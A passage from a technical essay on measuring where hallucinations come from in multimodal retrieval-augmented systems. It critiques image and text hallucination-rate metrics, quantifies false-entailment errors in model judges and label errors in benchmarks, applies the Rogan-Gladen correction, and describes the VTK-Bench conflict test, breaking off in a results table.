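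Some of Ji's appendix figures also add up to exactly 100%. On pages of scientific papers, with the right evidence and distractors, Claude 3.5 has 37.0% faithfulness, 56.0% hallucination and 7.0% self-knowledge. Ji's code may have used RAGChecker's definitions in some places, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's three figures on Visual-RAG with only distractors add up to 117.6%. We can safely conclude only that the published numbers can't all come from the published definitions. Ji mentions released scripts, which would be the place to check what the code calculated.

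Comparisons between hallucination rates may be unreliable, as well as the absolute values. Ji matched 200 ambiguous questions with 200 clear ones and found hallucination rates of 58.7% for the ambiguous questions and 49.2% for the clear ones. Accuracy was also lower for the ambiguous questions, at 17.6% against 23.5%. Ambiguous questions are plausibly harder, and the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on the claim labels.

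The results for distractors are less consistent. On pages of scientific papers, Qwen's hallucination rate was 55.3% with only the right evidence, 60.1% with distractors added and 66.2% with distractors alone, which fits Ji's conclusion that distractors increase hallucination. But on technical plots, Claude's rate was lower with distractors alone (55.1%) than with only the right evidence (75.2%).

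The formulas suggest one way this could happen. Claude's faithfulness on the plots was 12.7% with the right evidence and 10.1% with distractors. If the labels followed the published rules, the claims that were neither faithful nor hallucinated would be contradictions, making up 12.1% of claims with the right evidence and 34.8% with distractors. The hallucination rate would then have fallen because more claims conflicted with the evidence, which would not be an improvement. Because the figures have other problems, this only illustrates how the rate can mislead.

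### Counting false claims by what supports them

Ji stated that V-HR and D-HR were meant to show where a judge mistakenly finds that an image or a passage entails a hallucinated claim. That purpose was reasonable, but the verdicts alone can't reveal such a mistake, because a claim judged to be entailed is not counted as hallucinated.

*GraphLoom* uses one model to check and revise its answers and a different one, MiniCheck, to calculate the final rate of unsupported claims. This avoids grading the answers with the same model that guided their revision. But MiniCheck only checks whether retrieved facts and a written description of the scene support each claim, so it could still accept a false claim if either source contained the error. It also returns a single rate for all the evidence together, so it can't separate errors that the image supports from errors that the text supports.

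A better calculation begins with truth. The evaluator first uses human labels or a gold answer to find the false claims. Only then do the flags matter. Each false claim goes into one of four groups, and the evaluator divides the size of each group by the total number of false claims. The kettle answer has three:

| What appears to support the claim | False claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | None | 0 |
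| Text only | The kettle is blue | 1/3 |
| Both image and text | None | 0 |
| Neither | The kettle holds 2 litres; it was made in Germany | 2/3 |

The repaired V-HR adds the image-only share to the share that both the image and the text support, which gives 0 here. The repaired D-HR adds the text-only share to that same shared portion, which gives 1/3.

The four groups are more informative than the two rates. Suppose that, of ten false claims, text alone supports four, both image and text support three, and neither supports the other three. V-HR is then 30% and D-HR is 70%. They add up to 100%, as if every false claim had a supporting source, because both rates count the three claims supported by image and text, which offsets the three unsupported claims.

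The total number of false claims should appear next to the shares. If a model makes 50 claims and the only false one has textual support, its text-only share is 100%, which is a poor measure of how often the text misleads it.

A gold answer rarely mentions everything that is true. If the gold answer about the kettle left out the stove, that omission wouldn't make the claim about the stove false. An evaluator should count a claim as false only if the reference contradicts it. Claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts need a human label or a separate group.

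The "neither" group may also need to be split. In the kettle answer, it contains one claim that the passage contradicts and one that neither source mentions, and these need different fixes. The stored verdicts are enough to tell them apart.

A genuine, up-to-date photo of the right object can't establish something false about that object. So if a false claim is in the image-only group, either the judge has made a mistake or the picture is misleading, perhaps because the search returned a photo of a similar blue kettle. A high V-HR would therefore often indicate a problem with the judge or the retrieved images, while a high D-HR could also mean that the documents contain errors.

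These shares still describe support and not cause, since the model might have written "blue" without having read the passage.

### Noise sensitivity, a similar measure for text

For text alone, RAGChecker already has something close to this repair. Ru and colleagues measure "noise sensitivity", the share of all claims that a retrieved passage entails but the gold answer doesn't. They split it into relevant noise sensitivity, which counts wrong claims from passages that also contain something in the gold answer, and irrelevant noise sensitivity, which counts those from passages that don't.

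The passage about the kettle is relevant because it gives the right capacity, but it also supports the wrong colour. Noise sensitivity for the kettle answer is therefore 1/4. RAGChecker's hallucination rate is 2/4, counting the claims about capacity and country. The repaired text share is 1/3 because it divides by the three false claims instead of all four. Dividing the noise sensitivity (1/4) by the share of claims that are wrong (3/4) gives the same result.

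Ragas, another evaluation tool, also has a measure called *noise sensitivity*. Its documentation describes the same two checks of each claim, one against the correct answer and one against the retrieved text. But the printed formula leaves out the second check and divides the number of incorrect claims by the total number of claims. Taken literally, it gives the kettle answer a score of 3/4, which is just the error rate. Anyone using the measure should check that the code counts only the errors that a retrieved passage supports.

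Ru and colleagues tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models, on 4,162 questions. Relevant noise sensitivity ranged from 26.2% to 36.5%, and irrelevant noise sensitivity from 3.5% to 6.1%. The researchers suggest that models tend to trust a useful passage as a whole, including the parts that don't help. For example, a model that found the capacity in the kettle passage might accept the colour too.

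With the stronger search method, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, but its relevant noise sensitivity rose from 26.2% to 28.9%, meaning that more of its wrong claims had support in the retrieved text. The other three models changed in the same directions.

These results also give a rough estimate of the repaired text share. With the weaker search method, 39.0% of GPT-4's claims were incorrect, and 8.7% were both incorrect and unsupported. Retrieved text supported the remaining 30.3%, or about 78% of the incorrect claims. Across the eight systems, this share ranges from about 78% to 92%.

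There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that retrieved text causes most errors. The first is that RAGChecker treats every claim the gold answer doesn't entail as incorrect, so a model that copies a true detail from a passage adds to its noise sensitivity if the gold answer omits that detail. Ru and colleagues intend their gold answers to be complete, and they used GPT-4 to expand the short answers in six of the ten subject areas. But a model's long answer can easily include true details that the gold answer doesn't list, so some of the claims counted in the 78% to 92% are probably true.

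The second reason is that the measures are named after causes that the calculation can't establish. Ru and colleagues attribute wrong claims that no passage entails to the model itself. But RAGChecker would count "2 litres" as the model's own hallucination even if the model had rounded up the figure in the passage. Conversely, it would attribute a false claim that appears in a passage to noise, even if the model would have made the same claim without the passage.

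Ru and colleagues asked annotators to choose between pairs of answers. RAGChecker's overall scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the annotators' preferences, compared with 0.70 between annotators. This supports using the tool to rank answers, but it doesn't test whether the tool assigns individual errors to the right source.

### Separate hallucination rates for images and text

Ji's main table often gives two hallucination rates, one for images and one for text. For Claude 3.5 on WebQA, they are 26.6% and 98.8%. If each rate is the share of claims that are neutral when the judge considers only that kind of evidence, it measures missing support. The high text rate would then mean that the passages support or contradict very little of what the model wrote, not that almost all of its hallucinations came from text.

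Suppose a model describes a photo perfectly, and the search also returns a passage about something else. The passage doesn't entail or contradict anything in the description, so the text hallucination rate is 100%, even though the description has no errors and the text may not have influenced it.

In the kettle answer, the passage is neutral about the German factory and the gas stove, so the text rate is 2/4. The rate includes the claim about the stove even though it is true and the photo supports it. Because the passage supports "blue", the rate omits that claim, although it is the only error that an evaluator could trace to the text.

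The image rate is also 2/4, because the photo is neutral about the capacity and the country. The overall hallucination rate is 1/4. A claim's merged label is neutral only if the claim is neutral for both kinds of evidence, so the overall rate can never be higher than the lower of the image and text rates, and it can't be calculated by adding or averaging them. If Claude's figures followed the definitions, at most 26.6% of its claims on WebQA could be neutral overall, even though its text rate is 98.8%.

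Claude's figures don't quite follow the definitions, because its text faithfulness of 10.7% brings the text total to 109.5%. The gap between images and text may still be real, since the appendix shows one in the same direction, with rates of 58% to 63% for images and 84% to 87% for text. The most likely explanation is that the images supported more of what Claude wrote than the passages did. An evaluator can't tell from either rate which claims were false, so they can't work out how many of Claude's errors the text supported.

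## How an unsupported claim comes to be counted as supported

Every rate based on evidence verdicts depends on the judge being right. The most damaging mistake for attribution is a false entailment, a verdict that an image or passage establishes a claim when it doesn't. If a judge wrongly decides that the photo of the kettle shows it was made in Germany, the evaluator counts the claim as supported and records the photo as its source.

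Even a judge that makes no mistakes can count an unsupported claim as supported if the evidence is bad. The search may have fetched a document about a different kettle, or the photo may include a misleading price tag.

### One wrong verdict is enough

In Ji's MM-RAGChecker, one entailment outweighs any number of other verdicts. The tool therefore labels an unsupported claim correctly only if the judge avoids a false entailment on every item. If the judge makes this error on a share f of pairs, and its errors on k items are independent, the chance of at least one is:

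1 − (1 − f)^k

A judge may compare a claim with six items of evidence and count it as supported if any one of them seems to support it. If the judge wrongly finds support in 5% of comparisons, and its errors are independent, it will count 1 − 0.95^6, or 26.5%, of unsupported claims as supported. If 30% of a model's claims were unsupported and the judge made no other errors, the evaluator would measure a rate of only 22%.

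Checking more evidence makes a false entailment more likely. Ji's answering model could receive ten items, and checking all of them would raise the chance to 40%. A system that retrieves ten items will therefore look better supported than one that retrieves two, even if they make identical claims.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that learned in training to associate kettles with Germany might accept the claim about the factory whatever evidence it receives. The chance of counting an unsupported claim as supported could range from 5%, if the judge's errors always fell on the same claims, to 30%, if they never did. An evaluator can measure this chance by running the full six-item check on claims that people have found to be unsupported and counting how many come out as supported.

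An easier check is to pair each claim with images and passages from unrelated questions, where almost any entailment must be false. This will probably underestimate how often false entailments occur, because for a claim about a kettle, a photo of a horse is easier to reject than a photo of a similar kettle. The evaluator could also require a second judge to confirm each entailment. If each judge wrongly found entailment 5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the chance of at least one false entailment among six items would fall to about 1.5%. But judges trained on similar data probably share many errors, and requiring both to agree would also reject some real support.

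### How often model judges are wrong

Language-model judges do well when both the claim and the evidence are text. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) tests three language models on 347 judgements about whether a caption supports, contradicts or omits a given detail. The models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 between the human annotators.

Models are worse at judging whether an image supports a claim than whether a text does. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares models' verdicts on text and image versions of an entailment task. The best models matched the human majority on more than 90% of the text pairs, but every family of models did worse with images. Several recognised about 90% of the cases where the image entailed the claim, but they did worse on neutral cases and much worse on contradictions, which they often labelled as neutral or entailment.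 The gap between text and images remained among pairs whose image version was neutral, so a different mix of labels can't fully explain it. Part of the gap may still come from clues in the wording that make the text version easier.

One cause of false entailment is a tendency to accept statements. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that generate text accepted 75% to 80% of absurd statements about images. CLIP and SigLIP, older kinds of model that only score how well a text matches an image, accepted about 12% and 8%. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model tested without the visual information labelled 84% or 90% of pairs as entailment, depending on the prompt. It also invented evidence for its verdicts. The original image contradicted a claim that a man was indoors washing dishes, but the model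 described visual evidence that "directly supports the statement".

This suggests testing any judge by replacing the image with a blank one. If the judge still labels the claim as entailed by the image, the verdict can't have come from the image.

Judges can also make too little use of an image they are given. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human choices by only 1 point on one benchmark and 3 points on another. The judges often preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong. One question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly said the name wasn't visible, and the other invented a name and said it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model,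 when asked directly, answered that the image didn't reveal the name.

Choosing between answers is a different task from checking one claim, so these results don't give a false-entailment rate. But they suggest that a judge might wrongly accept a specific claim like "made in Germany" more often than a vague one. Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version.

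A judge may also rely on its own knowledge. Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026), in *Visual Sanad*, showed 12 models images of Qur'an quotations with chapter and verse numbers, and asked whether the numbers were right. The images contained no copy of the cited verse to compare against, so the models had to remember it. GPT-5.5 accepted none of the false references, while most of the open-weight models accepted more than 80%. All the models read the numbers almost perfectly, so misreading them wasn't the problem.

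Remembering the verse was right in that test, but relying on memory would be a mistake in an entailment check. Suppose an answer correctly says that the kettle was made in Poland. A knowledgeable judge might recognise the kettle and return entailment, although neither the photo nor the passage shows where it was made. It would be treating its own knowledge as evidence from the photo. So a model that is better at recognising facts could be worse at this task unless it separates whether a claim is true from whether the photo or passage supports it.

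In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) give the most detailed figures on false entailment in a deployed system. They had three models judge 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, comparing each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and date. The share judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending largely on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, especially about claims that exaggerated the video's content. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) tests a smaller system that captions a video frame and compares the claim with the caption.

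The table below compares error rates from these tests. The rates for Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's judges are based on labels from one of the study's two annotators.

| Test | Judge | Unsupported or false claims accepted | Supported or true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against video transcripts (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello) | Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 46 | 5 of 55 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 46 | 5 of 55 |
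| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 46 | 3 of 55 |
| Invented claims against captions of video frames (*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*) | Caption and text judge | 3 of 14 | – |
| Qur'an references in images (Abtahi and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.2% | 35.7% |
| | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.2% | 0.3% |

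The tasks differ too much to rank the judges across tests, but the judges' results vary enough within each test that readers can infer little about a check's reliability from knowing only that a vision-language model did it. The human standard also varies between annotators. Against the other annotator's labels, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 12 claims, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to borderline exaggerations that the annotator was willing to accept.

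Some studies report precision instead, meaning the share of a judge's entailment verdicts that people confirm. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which checks evidence in long documents with images, two small open models had precisions of 78% and 65%. After Song and colleagues used small models to filter the evidence for MAVIS, annotators confirmed that the remaining documents supported 87.3% of the relevant facts. None of these figures can be used as f in the formula above, because precision also depends on what share of the pairs were really supported. If nearly all were, even a judge that marked every pair as supported would have high precision.

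*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) scores answers based on several kinds of media, claim by claim. When humans checked the claims, the scores agreed closely with people's opinions of the answers. The agreement was weaker when the checking was automated, which suggests that splitting answers into claims is sound and that the weak point is comparing those claims with images and video.

### A false visual source

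If a judge is worse with images than with text, its errors will make images look like the source of more mistakes. Suppose its false-entailment rate is 10% for images and 2% for text, and it checks three items of each kind. For a false claim that no evidence supports, the chance of at least one false entailment is:

- **Images:** 1 − 0.90^3 = 27.1%
- **Text:** 1 − 0.98^3 = 5.9%

For a set of such claims, the repaired V-HR would be about 27% and the repaired D-HR about 6%. Images would appear to support more than four times as many errors as text, although neither supported any. Because of a flaw in the judge, a developer might then spend months improving the model's vision.

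Retrieving different numbers of images and passages can make one source falsely appear to support claims more often than the other. Suppose a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that any given image or passage supports an unsupported claim, and its errors are independent. If the system retrieves five images and one passage, the claim has a 22.6% chance of being counted as supported by at least one image, but only a 5% chance of being counted as supported by the passage.

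To detect this, the evaluator can have people check a sample of the entailments for each kind of evidence and measure the error rates separately. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a judge that is excellent on text and poor on images could have the same average as one that is fairly good at both.

### When the evidence really does support a false claim

Suppose the search also returns a page about another kettle from the same maker, with the sentence "The kettle has a capacity of 2 litres." The page doesn't give a model number. A judge comparing it with the claim "The kettle holds 2 litres" can reasonably label the claim as entailed, but the claim is false for the kettle in the photo. The page is a distractor, and the error is in the retrieval.

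An evaluator can find out why a false claim was counted as supported by having a person check each item that the judge said entails it. The person answers two questions. Does the item establish the claim as written? If so, is the item about the right object? If the item doesn't establish the claim, the judge made an error. If it does but is about the wrong object, it is a distractor. If it establishes the claim and is about the right object, the evidence itself is wrong, like the original passage that called the red kettle blue.

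Adding the object's identity to the claim helps. If the claim reads "The kettle in the user's photo holds 2 litres", a careful judge has a reason to return "neutral" for a page about an unidentified kettle. But the judge would then need the user's photo as well as the page, and it might also reject the correct passage if the passage didn't identify the kettle.

Ji's test suite can be used to check the whole system by running each question with the right evidence alone, with distractors added, and with distractors alone. With only distractors, support for a false claim must come from a distractor or the judge. If people then confirm that most of the entailments are correct as written, better retrieval is likely to help more than a better judge.

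Support from one source can also hide a contradiction from another, as with the blue kettle. An evaluator can check the individual verdicts for a contradiction, but contradiction is the verdict that image judges are worst at. If a judge labels the photo neutral instead of contradictory, the conflict is missing from the record even before anyone merges the verdicts.

One way to find such conflicts is to have the judge also check an incompatible claim. If it finds that the passage entails "The kettle is blue" and the photo entails "The kettle is red", the two sources disagree, even if the judge never reported a contradiction. If it finds that the same photo entails both colours, its verdicts on that photo are unreliable.

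The rule for counting errors can have a similar effect. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write better captions, a judge uses the image to mark claims as verified, false or ambiguous. Only false claims count as hallucinations, so the paper calls its hallucination count conservative. This makes sense if the aim is to punish only clear mistakes, but an unsupported claim like "made in Germany" could go uncounted.

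### Captions, scanned text and words in pictures

An evaluator can attribute a claim to an image or a passage only by telling the two apart. Many systems make this harder by turning images into text.

A caption rarely mentions what is absent from the frame. If a claim mentions a car and the frame has none, the caption will describe what is there, so a judge may label the claim neutral rather than contradictory. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, the judge labelled 7 of the 11 invented claims it caught as neutral and only 4 as contradictory. The system caught those 7 because it treated neutral as a failure, and it would have missed them if it had looked only for contradictions.

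A caption can also contain information that didn't come from the picture. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model wrote 14,589 captions for a judge to read in place of the images. For 8,071 of them, the prompt included other questions about the same image and their answers. A text check found that 2,332 captions repeated an answer to some question about the image, and the researchers kept them because an answer is often just the name of the subject. The captioning model never received the benchmark's own question or answer, which limits the risk. But a judge who reads "a kettle made in Poland" can't know whether the country was visible in the image or came from the text in the prompt. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit, the judges couldn't see the video frames, so they could count a claim as unsupported when it described something visible that nobody mentioned.

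Scanned documents raise a similar problem. Ji stores pages as images together with text that software has read from them. If a page gives the kettle's capacity as 1.7 litres, the claim could receive the image flag, the text flag or both, even though the page is the only source. Ji also warns that errors in reading the text can inflate the hallucination rate. If the software reads "1.7" as "17", a correct claim may lose its textual support.

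Even when the image and the passage are separate items, they often repeat each other. *One Fact, Many Places* looks at citations that support an answer but aren't listed as correct in the dataset. In at least 63% of these, an image restated a listed passage or a passage restated a listed image. If a chart and a paragraph give the same number, crediting only one is arbitrary. Both flags should be 1, and they don't show which of the two the model used.

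Words printed in a picture are the hardest case because they can disagree with the rest of the picture. For example, a price tag that reads "blue kettle" might hang from the handle of a red kettle. The tag supports "blue" but the kettle's colour contradicts it, and a single verdict can't represent both.

In *What Color Is the Text?*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 16 models the name of one colour printed in another, such as "RED" in blue, and asked for the colour of the text. GPT-5.2 gave the printed word instead of the colour in 13.5% of cases when the question came as ordinary text, and in 25% when the question was also printed inside the image. The rate rose from 8% to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 12.5% to 47% for GPT-4o.

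The models also got most of the other answers wrong, partly because they had to choose from 59 colour names, many of them obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked separately at colours that a model had named correctly when the question came as ordinary text. When the question was inside the image, models gave the printed word in about 52% of these cases (95% confidence interval 35% to 67%), so they hadn't simply failed to recognise the colours. Covering part of the word or flipping it reduced this error.

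The same influence can affect a judge that reads images. In Abtahi and colleagues' test, adding a religious heading such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation" to an image raised the share of false references that InternVL3.5-38B accepted from 69% to 89%. It lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's share from 51% to 34%, so an evaluator can't assume that printed text always pushes verdicts in one direction.

Telling models to ignore the headings didn't fix their judgement. The instruction mostly made Qwen3-VL-32B reject more references, so it accepted fewer false ones (43% instead of 52%) but also rejected more true ones (46% instead of 36%).

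A better approach is to cover the printed words in the image and have the judge check the claim again. If the image no longer entails the claim, the support came from those words. Evaluators could then record visible content, printed words and separate text passages as different kinds of support. Recording printed words separately would be especially useful for charts and scanned pages, where almost every claim depends on them.

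### Claims that need two sources

Judging each item separately can also cause the opposite error, where a supported claim is counted as unsupported. In the building example, the photo shows which building it is and the passage gives its date. Together they establish the claim, but a strict judge marks it unsupported because neither is enough alone.

A judge that checks one item at a time misses this joint support, which can considerably inflate the rate of unsupported claims it reports. Suppose that, of 100 claims, 65 are each supported by a single item, 15 only by a combination of items, and 20 by nothing. Even if the judge assessed every item correctly, it would report 35% of claims as unsupported instead of 20%.

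*M2-Verify* (2026), a test of scientific claims, avoids this by treating each figure and its caption as one body of evidence and telling the model to use nothing else. Judging everything together also removes the multiplication problem, since there is only one verdict per claim. But that verdict may be less accurate, because the judge has more material to read and may rely too much on the text and too little on the images. The verdict also doesn't show which items affected it.

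Combining the two methods would keep most of the benefits. The judge first checks each item separately, then checks all the items together for any claim that no single item entails. If the items together support the claim, the evaluator leaves out one item at a time and repeats the joint check. An item is necessary if the claim loses support without it. For the building, this would identify both the photo and the passage, and the evaluator could put the claim in a separate group instead of crediting one source. But if two passages gave the same date, the claim would still be supported after removing either one, so the evaluator would have to try removing both together.

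### When the reference label is wrong

The repaired V-HR and D-HR start from a list of false claims, so they inherit any mistakes in the labels. POPE, the test that asks whether particular objects are in a photo, takes its answers from the MSCOCO dataset. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 of its images by consensus:

| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
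| Yes, the object is present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, the object is absent | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels included parsley listed as broccoli and a scooter listed as a motorcycle. If a model also called the parsley broccoli, POPE marked it correct, so the label concealed a hallucination. After the relabelling, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models on the version of the test with randomly chosen absent objects. For InternVL2.5-26B, the number rose from 60 to 111. That model had the best average F1 of the 17 models under the old labels and came tenth under the new ones.

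Label errors can also make correct answers look wrong. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that chooses which parts of an image to examine. Of 234 answers that POPE's labels marked as wrong, 137 were correct under the new labels, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that most label errors in object detection datasets are objects that nobody annotated. Missing annotations matter more for tests of free descriptions than for POPE, where most of the objects labelled absent really are absent. A model describing a photo is likely to mention a person in the background because the person is there, and it will be marked wrong if the annotators missed them.

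Labels for materials can be even less certain. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) examines why models attribute the wrong properties to objects. In the study, a model identified objects as steel in 45.5% of cases where they weren't labelled as steel. The researchers looked at the 20 objects behind these apparent errors and found that 18 were visibly metallic. When those 18 weren't counted as errors, the false-positive rate fell to 4.5%.

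The same check did not change the rate for rubber (44.4%), paper (41.9%) or leather (26.0%), and it lowered the rate for ceramic only slightly, from 32.5% to 27.5%. Bad labels therefore explained nearly all the apparent errors for one material but none for three others, so no single correction would have worked for all five.

The 4.5% figure may be slightly too generous. A metallic object could be aluminium, so some of the 18 answers may still have been wrong. Checking only apparent errors can also improve a model's score but never lower it. An evaluator can avoid this by also relabelling some of the answers marked correct, or all of them, as Neuhaus and Hein did.

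A wrong label like "not steel" puts a true claim on the list of false ones. If the judge then correctly finds that the photo shows a steel pan, the claim counts towards V-HR, and the evaluator would look for the visual source of a mistake the model never made. When an image appears to support a claim labelled false, the label is worth checking as well as the judge.

### Correcting the overall rate

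If an evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can correct the observed rate of unsupported claims. Let a be the share of supported claims that the judge calls unsupported, and b the share of unsupported claims that it calls supported. If t is the true unsupported rate, the observed rate has two parts:

observed = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

The first part is the unsupported claims that the judge catches, and the second is the supported claims that it wrongly flags. Rearranging gives:

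t = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a is 5% and b is 26.5%, the figure for six items above. If the observed rate is 25.6%, the true rate is (0.256 − 0.05) / 0.685, or about 30%.

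Both error rates must describe the final label for a claim, because b depends on how many items the judge checks, so a 5% error rate on single pairs can't be used directly in the formula.

The correction can raise or lower the observed rate. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals a / (a + b), which is about 16% in this example. Below that, the judge reports too many unsupported claims, and above it too few. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by humans, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Its errors would cancel out if about 20% of all pairs were similar, so the correction would barely change an observed rate near 20%.

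An evaluator can correct the image and text flags in the same way, using separate error rates for each. The true share of claims with support from an image is (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b), where a is the false-entailment rate and b is the missed-entailment rate. In the earlier example, false entailments gave 27.1% of unsupported claims an image flag. The correction reduces that share to zero, so the image no longer appears to be a source of those claims.

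#### How many human labels it takes

The error rates come from a sample of claims that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. If n is the number of claims that only the judge has checked, and people have found m₁ claims in the sample to be supported and m₂ to be unsupported, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/m₁ + t²b(1 − b)/m₂] / (1 − a − b)²

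In the example with a true rate of 30%, a random sample of 200 claims would contain about 140 supported and 60 unsupported claims. Even if the judge checked an unlimited number of further claims, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 6 points either side of the estimate. Halving that margin would take about 800 labels.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the example is unusually favourable because the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below that. If the same judge had approved 50% of answers instead of 30%, their formula would require nearly 900 labels, divided equally between right and wrong answers. In their tests on real human preferences, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

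The evaluator could also calculate the rate from the human labels alone. In the example above, 200 labels would again give a margin of about 6 points, so the judge adds almost nothing to the precision of the overall rate. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that using the labels alone is always more precise if a and b are equal and higher than about 15%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on the labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

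The judge is more useful if the evaluator can reuse its error rates for several models, but as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for each model. The rates might differ if one model writes vague claims and another adds convincing details. Checking a small sample from each new model would help to detect such differences.

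#### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when a judge can hardly distinguish supported from unsupported claims. In Abtahi and colleagues' test, MiniCPM-V 4.5 accepted 99.2% of false references and rejected 0.3% of true ones, so 1 − a − b is only 0.005. Dividing by 0.005 turns a 1-point error in the observed rate into a 200-point error in the corrected rate, and no realistic number of labels would make the correction reliable for such a judge.

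The evaluator's choice of sample also matters. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello selected roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had labeled supported and unsupported. This is an efficient way to find errors, but flagged claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. Each judge wrongly flagged between 5% and 9% of the supported claims in the sample. With an observed rate of 3.7%, even the lowest of these figures would make the formula give a negative share of unsupported claims, which is impossible.

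With a sample like this, the evaluator should instead calculate how often each verdict was right. The annotator agreed that 46 of the 51 claims Gemini flagged were unsupported and that all 50 it passed were supported. This suggests the true unsupported rate is about nine-tenths of the rate Gemini reported. The estimate is uncertain because, with a sample of only 50 passed claims, up to about 6% of all passed claims could still be unsupported. Since Gemini passed most of the claims in the full set, an error rate that high could more than double a low figure like 3.7%.

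The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for all claims. A judge that reads photos well may fail on charts, and a sample with unrelated images will underestimate errors on distractors. The evaluator can calculate a separate correction for each type of evidence, but each type needs its own human labels. Those labels must also be correct, since the formula counts any disagreement with them as the judge's error.

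Even a perfect correction changes only the overall rate of unsupported claims. If the judge marks 22% of claims as unsupported and the corrected figure is 30%, the evaluator knows that about 8 in every 100 claims were wrongly counted as supported, but not which ones. To trace a particular claim, such as "made in Germany", someone still has to look at the photo and the passage.

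## Tests in which the image, the text and prior knowledge give different answers

A question can give a strong hint about which source a model followed if each source points to a different answer. Checking what supports a claim doesn't reveal this. Suppose the photo shows a red kettle, the passage calls it blue, and the model would guess silver if it had neither. The answer "red" then suggests that the model used the photo, "blue" that it followed the passage, and "silver" that it relied on a language prior. If the passage had also said silver, that answer could have come from either the passage or the prior.

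Lu and colleagues used this design in VTK-Bench, which they published in November 2026. The letters stand for vision, text and knowledge.

### How VTK-Bench assigns an answer to a source

VTK-Bench has 300 samples, adapted from a set of unusual pictures by Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*. Each sample has one ordinary picture, two unusual ones and three possible answers. Option A is always the answer for the ordinary picture, and B and C are the answers for the unusual ones. In one sample, which asks for a number, the options are 4, 6 and 8. If the pictures showed drones, the stages would look like this:

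| Stage | Propellers in the picture | Number suggested by the text | A (4) | B (6) | C (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 4 | 4 | Image, text and prior | – | – |
| Second screen | No picture | None | Prior | – | – |
| First conflict | 8 | 6 | Prior | Text | Image |
| Second conflict | 6 | 8 | Prior | Image | Text |

A sample counts only if the model chooses A in both screens. The first screen is meant to show that the model can do the basic task, and the second that it associates drones with four propellers. Without that association, a later answer of 4 might only be a guess.

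Each sample that passes gives two conflict answers, and Lu and colleagues assign each one to the source that matches the chosen option. The score for a source is:

share = answers matching the source / all conflict answers

They also calculate a softer score from the model's token probabilities. The model has to answer with a single letter, and the researchers take the five most likely tokens at that point. They add up the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same option, which gives a total P for each source, and then divide:

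soft score = P(source) / [P(image) + P(text) + P(prior)]

For example, if the totals are 0.5 for the prior, 0.3 for the image and 0.1 for the text, the soft scores are 56%, 33% and 11%. The first method would assign the whole answer to the prior.

### Results for 11 open models

Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The last three columns show the share of conflict answers that matched each source:

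| Model | Samples that passed both screens | Image | Text | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.7% | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.3% | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 96.3% | 69.7% | 1.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.0% | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 97.0% | 51.2% | 8.9% | 39.9% |
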